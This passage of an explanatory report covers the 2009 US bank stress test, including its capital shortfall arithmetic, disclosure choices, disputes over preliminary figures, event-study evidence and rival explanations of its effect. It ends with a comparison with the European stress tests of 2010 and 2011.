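Together, the nineteen banks were about $72 billion short of the 4 percent line, but the supervisors put the need at $185 billion. Most of the difference arises because one bank's surplus cannot cover another's shortfall. Counted separately, ten banks were short by a combined $152 billion, more than twice the net figure, and the other nine had $79 billion more than they needed. JPMorgan Chase had a surplus of about $28 billion, but that money belonged to its own shareholders and was not available to Citigroup, which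 was $73 billion short.

The remaining $33 billion comes from items left out of the simple sum. One was the roughly $700 billion of risk-weighted assets that supervisors added for the new accounting rules. If all of it had fallen on the ten weaker banks, they would have needed a combined $28 billion more capital to meet the 4 percent line. Another was the dividends on the $216 billion of preferred stock that the nineteen banks had sold the Treasury, which at 5 percent a year would come to more than $20 billion over two years. Tax relief, also left out, reduced the shortfall.

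This table covers the ten banks that needed a buffer. The second column of figures is the simple sum, and the last three come from the results paper.

| $ billions | Losses | Gap before tax and dividends | Need at end of 2008 | Change by May 2009 | Final buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 136.6 | 39.7 | 46.5 | −12.7 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | 104.7 | 72.6 | 92.6 | −87.1 | 5.5 |
| Wells Fargo | 86.1 | 11.8 | 17.3 | −3.6 | 13.7 |
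| Morgan Stanley | 19.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 | −6.5 | 1.8 |
| PNC | 18.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| SunTrust | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| GMAC | 9.2 | 5.5 | 6.7 | +4.8 | 11.5 |
| Regions | 9.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Fifth Third | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| KeyCorp | 6.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 411.9 | 151.7 | 185.0 | −110.4 | 74.6 |

The nine banks that needed no additional capital were American Express, BB&T, Bank of New York Mellon, Capital One, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, MetLife, State Street and U.S. Bancorp. Ranking the banks by losses alone would have misled investors about which were weak, because some of these nine also faced heavy losses. JPMorgan Chase would lose $97.4 billion, not much less than Citigroup's $104.7 billion, but it started with $87.0 billion of common equity and Citigroup with $22.9 billion. American Express had the highest loss rate,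 at 14.3 percent of its loans, but would still earn more than it lost.

Almost the whole shortfall was in common equity. The same calculation on Bank of America's total Tier 1 capital of $173.2 billion leaves $124.4 billion, or 7.6 percent of risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the required 6 percent. The bank fell short because too much of its capital was preferred stock. Only GMAC and Regions had to raise any new Tier 1 capital, $9.1 billion and $0.4 billion respectively. The other eight banks with a shortfall could in principle have met the test by converting capital they already had into common equity.

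### How $185 billion became $75 billion

The $185 billion was the capital needed as of the end of 2008. By May, some banks had sold businesses, issued shares or arranged to swap preferred stock for common stock, and supervisors counted any such deal that a bank had completed or contracted. They also gave credit for revenue in the first quarter of 2009, which at many of the banks beat the assumptions of the more adverse scenario, by a total of almost $20 billion. Together these changes reduced the need by $110 billion.

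Citigroup accounts for $87.1 billion of the $110 billion reduction. Its offers to exchange preferred stock for common stock, announced on 27 February, cut its capital need by $58.1 billion. So more than half of the total reduction came from one bank changing the form of capital it already had. By the logic of the test, the exchange made Citigroup better able to absorb losses, but it raised no new money.

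Supervisors took a smaller item, $1.8 billion, off Bank of America's capital need because the government's asset guarantee would have lowered the bank's risk-weighted assets. The guarantee never took effect, so this deduction looks doubtful in hindsight.

GMAC's shortfall rose instead, from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion. GMAC lent mainly to buyers and dealers of General Motors and Chrysler cars, and both carmakers were close to bankruptcy. The GAO later explained that supervisors had set GMAC's figure cautiously because nobody knew how much the bankruptcies would cost it.

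The final $75 billion is close to the $72 billion gap in the combined totals only by coincidence. The $72 billion is what remains after subtracting strong banks' surpluses from weak banks' shortfalls at the end of 2008, while the $75 billion includes only the weak banks' shortfalls, after several months of improvements to their capital.

### What an outsider could and could not reproduce

For Bank of America, the supervisors published estimated losses on each main type of loan as well as the total. First mortgages would lose $22.1 billion, or 6.8 percent, second mortgages $21.4 billion, or 13.5 percent, and credit cards $19.1 billion, or 23.5 percent. The rest of the losses would come from business loans, commercial property, securities, trading and other items.

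An investor who disagreed with one of these estimates could replace it. The second-mortgage figures imply that the bank held about $159 billion of such loans. If the investor expected 20 percent of that to be lost, the estimated loss and the pre-tax gap would each rise by about $10 billion. This makes the results more useful than a single pass or fail grade, because a reader who disagrees about mortgages can still use the rest. Some of the published rates can mislead, though. KeyCorp's credit-card loss rate was 37.9 percent, but the loss amounted to only $2 million.

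An outsider could not work out how the gap of $39.7 billion became a published need of $46.5 billion. Bank of America would lose $48.8 billion before tax, so tax relief could have been anywhere from zero to $17.1 billion, depending on how much of the resulting deferred tax asset the capital rules allowed. Any relief would have reduced the gap, so preferred dividends and the assets returning to the balance sheet must have outweighed it by nearly $7 billion. The results paper does not break down any of these items by bank. An analyst could estimate them from the bank's accounts, but if the total was wrong, could not tell which estimate was responsible. The loss estimates were even harder to check, because the banks' own figures and the supervisors' reasoning stayed private.

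Congress had set up the Congressional Oversight Panel to monitor the bank rescue, and the panel asked two academics, Eric Talley and Johan Walden, to review the stress test method. *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009), the panel's June report, records that they thought the model reasonable and conservative. But they had open questions about how supervisors had tailored the calculation to each bank and about the quality of the data the banks had reported on themselves. Outsiders could not rerun the test with different assumptions. This mattered by June because unemployment had already reached 9.4 percent in May, while the more adverse scenario assumed an average of 8.9 percent for 2009. The panel expected the actual average to exceed that figure if the rate kept rising, and it wanted the test repeated if that happened.

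Despite these serious gaps, the published lines were informative. The simple sum, which leaves out tax, dividends and the extra assets, identifies exactly the ten banks that the supervisors found short. Two others, BB&T and U.S. Bancorp, clear the 4 percent line by less than $1 billion, so an outsider would have been right to be less sure about them.

### Publishing the method first and the results second

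American bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, usually for fear that news of a weakness will frighten depositors and lenders before the bank can fix it. But in 2009 uncertainty was itself frightening them, and the supervisors wrote in the results paper that greater clarity would make the exercise "more effective at reducing uncertainty and restoring confidence". Geithner (2009) also argued in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program* that people and markets needed the information to judge the banks' strength.

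The Federal Reserve published the method on 24 April, along with the scenarios, the template and an account of how the teams checked each type of asset. The aim, according to its press notice, *Board publishes white paper on process and methodologies* (2009), was to help analysts and the public understand the coming results. Analysts had almost two weeks to study and criticise the test before they knew officially which banks it would hurt. Publishing the method first also constrained the supervisors somewhat, since they could not easily change it to rescue a particular bank. But the paper left out the indicative loss rates and the 6 and 4 percent thresholds, so the supervisors kept some discretion.

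On 6 May the heads of the agencies and the Treasury announced the thresholds and listed what they would disclose. The Federal Reserve (2009) released the results at 5 p.m. the next day, after the stock market had closed. The release covered losses and loss rates by type of loan, revenue and reserves, and the buffer for each of the nineteen banks. It also included the indicative loss rates. The supervisors published results only for the more adverse scenario. The Congressional Oversight Panel praised the release as unprecedented but asked for the baseline results too. With results for both scenarios, investors could have seen which banks depended most on the recession being mild.

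### The dispute over the preliminary figures

The supervisors gave the banks preliminary figures in late April, and some of the figures leaked. On 28 April the Associated Press (2009), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that regulators had told Bank of America and Citigroup that they might need more capital. Both banks planned to rebut the findings.

Two days after the results came out, Enrich and colleagues reported that two weeks of "intense bargaining" had led to large reductions in the shortfalls. Relying mostly on unnamed sources, they wrote that at least half of the banks had objected. Some bankers thought the Federal Reserve had underestimated their revenue and their ability to cut costs, and others wanted credit for deals still under way. Wells Fargo's chairman, Richard Kovacevich, had publicly called the tests "asinine", and officials worried that the bank might sue.

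According to the article, Bank of America's shortfall fell from more than $50 billion to $33.9 billion, Citigroup's from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion, Wells Fargo's from $17.3 billion to $13.7 billion and Fifth Third's from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. SunTrust won a reduction after finding mathematical errors in the Federal Reserve's work. PNC's shortfall rose. Its executives believed on Wednesday that the bank needed no more capital, but learned on Thursday morning, hours before publication, that it was $600 million short.

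Officials replied that they had listened to the banks while keeping the test rigorous, and that some of the revisions reflected strong first-quarter profits. The article notes that examiners often show a bank their preliminary findings and change them after hearing its response. Naked Capitalism's *Details on Banks’ Victory Over Treasury in Stress Tests Emerge* (2009), a post on a blog critical of the bank rescue, rejected the comparison with ordinary examinations. It argued that the banks, and Wells Fargo in particular, had attacked the stress tests before they began and had acted as though they were at least the supervisors' equals.

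The published results make it hard to call the reductions for Wells Fargo and Fifth Third secret concessions. The banks' earlier figures, $17.3 billion and $2.6 billion respectively, are exactly the needs that the supervisors published for the end of 2008. The same table lists the later reductions as capital actions and first-quarter results, and the Federal Reserve had announced in its design paper of 24 April that the final figures would include both. Citigroup's "about $35 billion" is also close to the $34.5 billion left after subtracting its exchange offers from its original need. The further drop to $5.5 billion probably reflects its other transactions and first-quarter results, which the supervisors valued at $29 billion.

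Bank of America's reduction is harder to explain, because its reported preliminary figure was higher than the $46.5 billion from which the published calculation starts. The supervisors must have changed something that the table does not show. A spokesman for the bank said "It wasn't lobbying" and attributed the reduction to first-quarter results and errors by the regulators.

The press reports do not show that supervisors gave in to pressure on the loss estimates, and the increases at PNC and GMAC count against that idea. The critics have a better case about discretion, because supervisors had to decide which unfinished deals were certain enough to count, and for Citigroup that decision was worth billions of dollars. Because the Federal Reserve did not publish the preliminary figures with reasons for each change, the public had to rely on anonymous accounts from people with an interest in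 the outcome. The GAO later examined the initial results, the adjustments and the Federal Reserve's reasons for them, and judged the process mostly successful.

### The deadlines

*Joint statement by Federal Reserve, Treasury, FDIC, and OCC* (Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues, 2009), issued on 6 May, gave the ten banks until 8 June to submit a capital plan and have it approved, and until 9 November to have the capital in place. Each plan had to list specific steps, such as selling shares, converting preferred stock or selling businesses, and supervisors encouraged banks to look for private money first. The plans were not supposed to rely on higher revenue in the near term. Each bank also had to explain how it would repay the government's earlier investments, and to review whether its managers and directors were up to the job.

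A bank that could not find private investors could apply to sell convertible preferred stock to the Treasury. The limit was normally 2 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, with more available on request. That normal limit was about $33 billion for Bank of America, nearly its whole shortfall, and about $3.5 billion for GMAC, less than a third of what it needed.

The results also affected any of the nineteen banks that wanted to leave the rescue program by buying back the preferred stock it had sold to the Treasury in 2008. The bank had to keep enough capital afterwards to satisfy the test and show that it could borrow for terms of more than five years without an FDIC guarantee.

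## What followed publication, and the rival explanations

On 9 November 2009, the day of the deadline, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that all of the ten banks except GMAC had raised enough capital to meet their targets. Together, the ten had increased their Tier 1 common capital by more than $77 billion, against a combined target of $74.6 billion. About half of the increase was new money from investors, who bought $39 billion of common stock and similar securities. The banks also converted $23 billion of preferred stock into common stock and gained $9 billion by selling businesses and portfolios of assets. The rest came from smaller items, such as lower dividends and better revenue than expected.

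Banks started raising capital as soon as the results were out. By early June, the Congressional Oversight Panel counted $48.2 billion that the nineteen banks had raised or announced plans to raise, most of it in shares. Banks could borrow without government help again, but it was expensive. In May, Citigroup sold ten-year bonds without an FDIC guarantee at 5.6 percentage points above the Treasury's borrowing rate, compared with 1.3 points for a similar Citigroup bond before the crisis.

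GMAC could not raise enough private money. According to the trade magazine FI Showroom, the Treasury bought $3.79 billion of new GMAC securities, less than the $5.6 billion the Federal Reserve had expected in May, and converted $3 billion of the preferred stock it already held into common stock. The money came from the Treasury's rescue program for the car industry.

No bank applied for public money from the Capital Assistance Program, which closed on 9 November. Ross and colleagues report that the Treasury took this as a sign that the test had worked, but they add that banks may have stayed away because of the program's cost and stigma. Both could be true, since the program's 9 percent dividend and limits on executive pay gave any bank that could sell shares a good reason to do that instead. The recapitalisation was also less private than the unused fund suggests. Citigroup closed most of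 its gap by exchanging preferred stock for common stock, which left the Treasury owning about 36 percent of the company.

### Shares and credit spreads before and after 7 May

The American stock market reached its lowest close on 9 March 2009 and had been rising for two months when the supervisors published the results. The recovery in bank shares between January and May therefore began before publication, though the results may have added to it.

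Credit default swaps give a second measure. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the bank defaults on its bonds. Traders quote the premium, or spread, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a spread of 300 basis points means paying $300,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds. The Panel cites a research firm's finding that spreads for Citigroup and Bank of America fell by more than a third in the week of the results, as news of them leaked. Short interest in the nineteen banks, meaning the shares that investors had borrowed and sold in the hope that prices would fall, dropped by 20 percent between 7 and 29 May.

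Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later joined the Federal Reserve's board, called the test "remarkably successful" in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Federal Reserve, 2025). He noted that swap spreads for large banks returned to their levels from before the acute stage of the crisis, and that bank lending took longer to recover. But much else was changing in those months, so comparing prices before and after the test cannot show how much it contributed.

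### The New York Fed event study

An event study tries to separate the effect of particular news on particular shares from the general movement of the market. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) is the main event study of the 2009 test. All three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the Federal Reserve System, which had led the test. They compared eighteen of the nineteen tested banks with the next fifty largest listed banks. They left out the nineteenth, GMAC, because its shares did not trade publicly.

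For each bank they calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × return on an index of financial shares)

where α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it moves with the index. They estimated both from daily prices between July 2006 and June 2007, before the crisis. If a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the index rises 5 percent, the formula predicts a 6 percent gain. If the share actually rises 16 percent, the abnormal return is 10 percent.

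They added up abnormal returns over four short windows. The first covers Geithner's speech of 10 February. The window of 23–25 February covers the joint statement on keeping banks private, testimony by Bernanke and the terms of the Capital Assistance Program. The others cover the method paper in April and the results in May. These are the returns with larger banks counting for more:

| Abnormal return, percent | 9–11 Feb | 23–25 Feb | 23–27 Apr | 6–8 May |
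|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine listed banks later found short | +1.2 | +16.8 | +2.4 | +10.1 |
| Nine banks later found adequate | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Next fifty banks | −1.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The late-February news raised the share prices of the weak banks but had almost no effect on those of the strong ones, ten weeks before the supervisors named either group. Investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak. In fact, the two groups' share prices had begun to diverge in January, before Geithner announced any test.

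In May, share prices rose at banks that had just learned they were short of capital. Morgan (2011) admits in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* that this surprised the team at first. A likely reason is that investors had feared worse. Most forecasts of the total shortfall had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion, but the published figure was $75 billion.

To check this, the team had to separate the shortfall each bank announced from the one investors expected. Suppose two banks of the same size each announce a $5 billion shortfall, but investors had expected $10 billion at one and $2 billion at the other. The first bank's shares should rise and the second's should fall, so comparing shortfalls with returns would show no relationship. In the team's data, too, the size of the shortfall alone explained almost none of the variation in May returns.

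The team then used each bank's jump in late February as a stand-in for the expected shortfall, reasoning that reassurance about nationalisation and public capital mattered most to the banks investors thought were weakest. For a given February jump, a larger announced shortfall now went with a lower return in May, and the jump and the shortfall together explained about 62 percent of the variation in May returns. The team concluded that investors already knew which banks were short of capital but learned something from how much each one needed.

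The conclusion about which banks were short of capital is well supported. The conclusion about the size of the shortfalls is weaker, because it rests on eighteen banks and an indirect measure of expectations. The February jump could also reflect a higher β. A bank with little capital left has a more volatile share price, so its β was probably higher in 2009 than before the crisis. If the true β had risen from 1 to 2, a 5 percent rise in the index would produce a 5 percent "abnormal" return without any news about the bank. Shares in the same fragile banks would then jump whenever the market rose, in February and in May. Leaks are also a problem, because newspapers had reported some of the results before the May window opened.

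Swap spreads help separate two pieces of news in the February window, which share prices cannot do. One was reassurance that the government would not nationalise the banks, and the other was the terms on which it would inject capital. Peristiani and colleagues argue that the terms mattered mainly to shareholders, whose ownership could be diluted, while nationalisation threatened bondholders too. Spreads for the weak banks fell by 29 to 45 basis points relative to the strong ones in that window, which suggests that the reassurance had an effect of its own. They fell by another 59 basis points relative to the strong banks around the release of the results. These figures come from only fifteen banks.

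Other research mostly supports the view that stress tests inform investors, though less of it concerns 2009. Morgan cites Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrarajah Nimalendran, who had earlier found that banks were no harder to understand than other companies in normal times. They used patterns in share trading to show that banks became much more opaque during the crisis, and concluded that the 2009 test provided new information and helped stabilise the system.

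Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner point out that an ordinary event study can miss information because it averages price changes. If good news raises five banks' share prices by 4 percent and bad news lowers five others' by 4 percent, the average change is zero. Their own evidence, which goes beyond such averages, indicates that investors learn about both the tested banks and the industry from the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, reach a similar view from the reactions of several kinds of asset. They find that investors use the announcements to judge both how resilient a bank is and how much it may soon pay its shareholders. But Heitz and Wheeler, reviewing studies of share prices around American and European tests, describe the findings as mixed.

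### Comparable, published information

The supervisors' explanation is that the test gave investors figures they could not get elsewhere. Some investors had stayed away because a bank's losses might be ruinous. Once a credible examiner had estimated how much capital the bank needed, they could work out a price for its shares. On this view, the bad news did little harm because investors had feared worse. Feldberg told Congress that publishing the results calmed investors' worst fears and was perhaps more important than the capital the banks had to raise.

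The purchase of $39 billion of new stock is good evidence for this explanation. A promise to protect depositors and bondholders would not have made the stock safe, so the buyers needed some reason to think that the losses would not reach them. Analysts also reused the published method. The Panel describes an analysis for the Financial Times that applied the test's capital thresholds to some 7,900 smaller banks and estimated that they needed another $24 billion.

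The timing is harder to explain, because the largest jump in the weak banks' shares came in February, when nobody outside the banks, including the supervisors, had comparable loss figures yet. Even after the supervisors published their reasoning, outsiders could not check most of it, so the figures helped only if investors trusted the people who produced them.

### Public money as the reason for candour

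In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Kathryn Judge argues that people could trust a supervisor to disclose a giant bank's capital shortfall during a panic because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to find private money. She argues that regulators are reluctant to reveal bad news in public unless they can contain the damage. A supervisor who finds a $30 billion shortfall and has no money to cover it is under heavy pressure to report a smaller one. If the money is available, the supervisor can publish the true figure without causing a bank run.

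Barr similarly argues that the government backstop "played a big role" in the test's success. He adds that the use of public funds made rigour and transparency doubly important. Taxpayers already owned stakes in all but one of the nineteen banks, so a careless test would have put their money at risk.

This explanation fits the February jump well, because investors learned the terms of the public money then. It also explains why nobody used the program. A commitment to fill any gap encourages private investors to fill it themselves, since they no longer have to fear that the bank will fail if nobody else puts in the rest.

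However, much of the $700 billion was no longer available. By June, according to the Panel, about $245 billion had gone into banks and nearly $70 billion into the insurer AIG. The remaining $385 billion or so also had to pay for other programs. It was ample for a shortfall of $75 billion, or even $185 billion, but not for the $684 billion that the New York Fed had privately projected as an extreme case in late 2008. The backstop could therefore support an honest test only because the losses turned out to be manageable, which investors could not know until they saw the estimates.

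### An implied promise that none of the nineteen would fail

A more sceptical explanation is that investors cared little about the loss estimates and were reassured because the list of nineteen names showed them which banks the government would rescue whatever happened.

Bernanke's testimony to the Senate on 24 February gave them grounds to think so. As Peristiani and colleagues recount, he said that banks would neither pass nor fail the test and that he saw no reason to nationalise a bank "when it just isn't necessary". When Senator Jim Bunning asked whether some banks were too big to fail, he replied "Absolutely". He also called this a severe problem the country would have to address after the crisis, but an investor deciding that week whether to hold Citigroup's bonds could take considerable comfort from the "Absolutely".

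The official inquiry into the crisis, cited by Ross and colleagues, reported that some people saw the $100 billion threshold as a formal definition of too big to fail. Credit-rating agencies openly factored government support into banks' ratings. Moody's raised its ratings on the deposits and senior debt of the six largest banks because it expected "a very high probability of systemic support". Standard & Poor's wrote that Citigroup's rating would have been four notches lower without government help.

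About a week after the late-February announcements, shares in the next fifty banks, which were not tested, began to fall relative to other financial shares, while those of the tested banks held steady. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that investors may have realised that nobody had made any commitment to the smaller banks. But they also note that these banks' commercial property loans were worsening, which would have hurt their shares anyway.

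A promise to bondholders cannot explain everything that followed publication. The government had rescued Citigroup and Bank of America before the test, and their shares kept falling. In May, investors demanded 5.6 percentage points more to lend to Citigroup for ten years than to lend to the Treasury, which they would not have done if they had believed the government fully guaranteed the bank. The promise may still have helped shareholders indirectly, by making it less likely that the government would seize a bank and wipe them out.

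### Other measures and the recovery

By May the government had been supporting the banks for months. The FDIC guaranteed their new debt, the Treasury had bought their preferred stock, and the Federal Reserve lent to them and to the markets they depended on. On 18 March, the Federal Reserve announced it would buy up to another $1.15 trillion of mortgage-related securities and government bonds. Lower interest rates and cheaper funding raise a bank's profits and help its customers repay their loans. The economy began to recover in the summer. A test held in those months might have looked like a success whatever its design.

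Banks' profits were already improving when the results came out. Swap spreads could also have returned to normal during the rest of 2009 simply because the recession was ending. An event study covering three days in May provides little evidence about such slow changes.

Some people also credit the easing of accounting rules for securities on 9 April. Critics had warned that looser rules would let banks avoid recording losses and would damage investors' confidence. Seven of the nineteen banks adopted the change for their first-quarter accounts. The Panel calculated that the change could have reduced the required buffers by at most $5.6 billion, about $5 billion of it at Wells Fargo, so it explains very little of the fall in the capital need from $185 billion to $75 billion. The change may have done more for share prices, since it reduced the risk that a temporary fall in market prices would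 force a bank to report a large loss.

However, a general recovery is a weak explanation for the differences between banks. The New York Fed study measured returns against an index of financial shares, so the effect of news that helped all financial companies equally should largely cancel out. The weak banks still outperformed the strong ones in February and May.

### Telling the explanations apart

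The three days in late February are the most useful to study. The joint statement came on Monday, Bernanke's testimony on Tuesday and the terms of the public capital on Wednesday. Peristiani and colleagues treat the three days as one event and concede that they cannot easily tell which part moved shares most. Hourly share and swap prices might separate the effect of the assurance against nationalisation from that of the offer of capital, although investors could have guessed some of Wednesday's terms from Monday's statement.

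Researchers could also compare banks just above and just below the $100 billion threshold. If investors mainly valued an implied guarantee, borrowing costs should have fallen for the banks above it relative to similar banks below it, whatever the test found. But only a handful of banks were close to the threshold, and very few of the smaller banks had actively traded swaps, so researchers would have to use bond prices.

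If information was what mattered, analysts' estimates for each bank should have moved closer together after 7 May, for strong banks as well as weak ones. A guarantee would not have that effect, because it makes a bank's debts safer without revealing the size of its losses. The backstop's effect is the hardest to isolate, because nobody ran the same test in 2009 without public money behind it. Europe's tests of 2010 and 2011 are the nearest comparison, but they differed in other ways too.

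The existing evidence favours a combination of these explanations. The backstop and the assurance against nationalisation probably did most to lift the weak banks' shares in February, and the results then helped investors decide how much each bank's new stock was worth. Judge argues that the backstop was also a reason to believe the published figures, so that argument conflicts less directly with the information explanation than the idea of a blanket guarantee does. It is much less certain how much of the longer recovery was due to the test.

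### Was the scenario too mild?

If the supervisors had assumed too mild a recession, they would have reassured investors with figures that were too low. Many critics thought at the time that the assumed recession was too mild. The Panel quotes the economist Nouriel Roubini, who said in May that data for 2009 were already worse than the more adverse scenario. In March the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published central forecasts for American growth and unemployment that matched that scenario.

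Official statistics, as later revised, and the ten-city house-price index that the scenario used now allow a direct comparison:

| | Assumed 2009 | Actual 2009 | Assumed 2010 | Actual 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP | −3.3% | about −2.6% | +0.5% | about +2.7% |
| Average unemployment rate | 8.9% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Change in house prices | −22% | about −2% | −7% | about −1% |

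The critics were right about unemployment in 2009. Across 2009 and 2010 it averaged about 9.5 percent, well above the baseline and almost exactly what the more adverse scenario assumed. Supervisors had treated that scenario as roughly a one-in-ten risk.

House prices, by contrast, fell far less than in the more adverse scenario. A house worth $100,000 at the end of 2008 was worth about $96,000 two years later, rather than $73,000. This difference matters a great deal because mortgages and other consumer loans accounted for most of the projected loan losses. A borrower who loses a job but owns a house worth more than the mortgage can sell the house and repay the bank. If the house is worth less than the mortgage, the bank is likely to lose money.

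Early figures on losses point the same way. Halfway through the two years, John Dugan, who headed the OCC, compared losses at the eight large national banks in the test with half of the two-year projection. Actual losses were far lower, and revenue was better than the test had assumed, according to the agency's summary of his speech (OCC, 2010). Dugan called economic conditions "far more benign" than the adverse scenario, which is fair for growth and house prices but not for unemployment.

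Dugan's agency had helped run the test, so he was judging his own work. His method also assumed that losses would arrive evenly, and he acknowledged that they could be much worse in the second half. The GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve compare all nineteen banks' results with the projections once the two years were over and make the findings public.

Actual losses were lower than projected, which counts against the claim that the supervisors had hidden losses by assuming an easy recession. In May, Bernanke had defended the estimates by saying that the projected loss rates for the main types of loan were near the middle of the range in private studies. Measured against actual losses, the estimates turned out to be cautious. The lower losses do not by themselves prove that the scenario was severe enough, because a stress test is supposed to cover dangers that may never arrive, and the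 public support that accompanied this one probably helped to prevent some of the losses it projected.

### The Congressional Oversight Panel's criticisms

In its June report, the Panel asked supervisors to repeat the test for as long as banks held large amounts of troubled assets, not only if unemployment in 2009 exceeded the scenario's average. It also wanted banks to run their own tests in between and give regulators the results. Unemployment exceeded the assumed average, but supervisors did not repeat the test that year. The Federal Reserve's first annual review of large banks' capital came in 2011. Losses were running below the projections, so a second test in late 2009 might well have shown smaller shortfalls, but it would also have given investors a check on the first one.

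The Panel also questioned the data. Supervisors had estimated how much a bank might lose on its mortgages, but they had not checked whether it held all the mortgages it reported or had a legally enforceable claim on the houses. Those checks were left to ordinary audits and examinations, whose quality the crisis had put in doubt. Even a perfectly consistent comparison of the nineteen banks would have carried over any errors in their records.

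The strongest criticism concerned losses after 2010. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk argued that supervisors should also have estimated how far long-lasting assets would have fallen in value by the end of the test. In commercial property, for example, the Panel cited a study for Deutsche Bank that covered $582 billion of loans and found that $406 billion were unlikely to qualify for refinancing when they fell due. Only about $29 billion of those would fall due in 2009 or 2010, so a test that ended in 2010 could easily miss most of the refinancing problems, although the supervisors had also modelled loans that fell due later.

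Bernanke had answered this objection a month before the Panel reported. The reserves that banks had to hold at the end of 2010 already covered losses in 2011. Later losses would matter for the buffer only if they greatly exceeded the banks' earnings, and he did not expect them to.

That answer depends on how solid the earnings were, and the Panel doubted those too. Government guarantees and cheap loans from the Federal Reserve lowered the banks' borrowing costs during the test period. For example, cutting the average interest rate on $1 trillion of debt by half a percentage point would raise a bank's profits by $5 billion a year. The supervisors did not publish an estimate of this benefit for any of the nineteen banks, so investors could not tell how much of the projected revenue would remain once the support ended.

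## Europe's tests of 2010 and 2011: similar tools, weaker effect

European supervisors published stress test results for individual banks in July 2010 and July 2011. Like the American agencies in 2009, they used common scenarios and a common template. Within months of each test, some banks that had passed needed rescuing.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, an advisory group of national regulators, coordinated the 2010 test. A new EU agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), replaced the committee in January 2011 and ran that year's test.

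| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 91 | 90 |
| Years covered | 2010–2011 | 2011–2012 |
| Pass mark, share of risk-weighted assets | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 |
| Banks below it | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

These figures come from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) and the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). Each test covered about 65 percent of EU banking assets. In each year, five of the banks that fell short were Spanish, but Spain tested nearly all its banks, while other countries only had to cover half of their banking assets.

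Both tests found tiny shortfalls. In 2010 the shortfall was 0.03 percent of the banks' risk-weighted assets, compared with almost 1 percent in the final American results. The 2011 total was small partly because banks could count capital they raised up to the end of April. Without that capital, twenty banks would have been short by a total of €26.8 billion. Banks added roughly €50 billion from January to April, some of it probably because they knew the test was coming, so the test may have achieved more before its results were published than after.

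### National supervisors checked their own banks

In 2010 each country's supervisor was responsible for testing its own banks. Large international banks used their own models. For many smaller ones, supervisors applied a simpler calculation based on default and loss rates from the European Central Bank (ECB). The supervisors then met to compare the rates they had used, without revealing any bank's confidential figures.

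The EBA did more to check banks' figures in 2011. Its staff, along with experts on loan from national authorities, compared results across countries and sent banks' figures back for correction over three rounds of submissions. Some banks had forecast that their interest income would rise in the recession because they would charge borrowers more without paying much more for their own funding. The EBA capped such forecasts at the 2010 level, and after the review, the banks' combined interest income fell by about 10 percent in the adverse scenario.

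But the EBA still relied on the banks and national supervisors to judge the quality of the loans and had no direct contact with the banks during the test, according to *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, a comparison of American and European tests. Banks assumed very different default rates for the same type of loan in the same country. Some may have had safer customers, but the EBA concluded that its data were not detailed enough to tell. The American teams had dealt with this problem by running their own models on each bank's loan data.

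A national supervisor also had reasons to avoid finding a large capital gap. It had approved the bank's accounts and models in earlier years, and its own government might have to pay. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), when the EBA published the eight failures in 2011, those banks' national supervisors said publicly that the banks would have passed if the EBA had counted other capital and later fundraising. A ninety-first bank, a German lender with regional government owners, would also have failed, but it withdrew late in the process after the EBA refused to count some of its capital. The EBA could recommend, but not require, that a bank raise capital.

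### Government bonds

By 2010 investors feared that Greece, and perhaps Ireland and Portugal, would not repay their debts in full. European banks held large amounts of these governments' bonds. A bank keeps bonds it intends to trade in its trading book, where it records changes in market price. It keeps most others in its banking book, often until they fall due, and can usually value them there at cost unless it expects a default.

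The 2010 test assumed price falls from 4.2 percent for Slovenian bonds to 23.1 percent for Greek ones, but applied them only to the trading book. In *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures*, Blundell-Wignall and Slovik calculated that about 83 percent of the banks' EU government bonds were in the banking book. The simulated loss was €26 billion, or 2 percent of the banks' Tier 1 capital. Applying the same price falls to both books would have raised it to €165 billion, or more than 14 percent.

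A hypothetical bank with €10 billion of Greek bonds, split in the same proportions, would have recorded a loss of about €0.4 billion in the 2010 test. At the test's assumed prices, the whole holding would have lost €2.3 billion.

Officials justified leaving out the banking book on the grounds that no EU government would default in the next two years, because the new European rescue fund could lend to any that ran short of money. Blundell-Wignall and Slovik, writing for the OECD, thought this was reasonable for those two years. But many of the bonds would fall due later. Lenders also care about what happens if a bank fails, when whoever winds it up has to sell the bonds it holds at market prices, whichever book they are in.

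In 2011 the EBA required banks to set aside something for banking-book bonds as well. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* describes these bonds as untested in 2011, which is not quite right. For the lowest-rated bonds short of default, the EBA assumed a 36.15 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if it happened:

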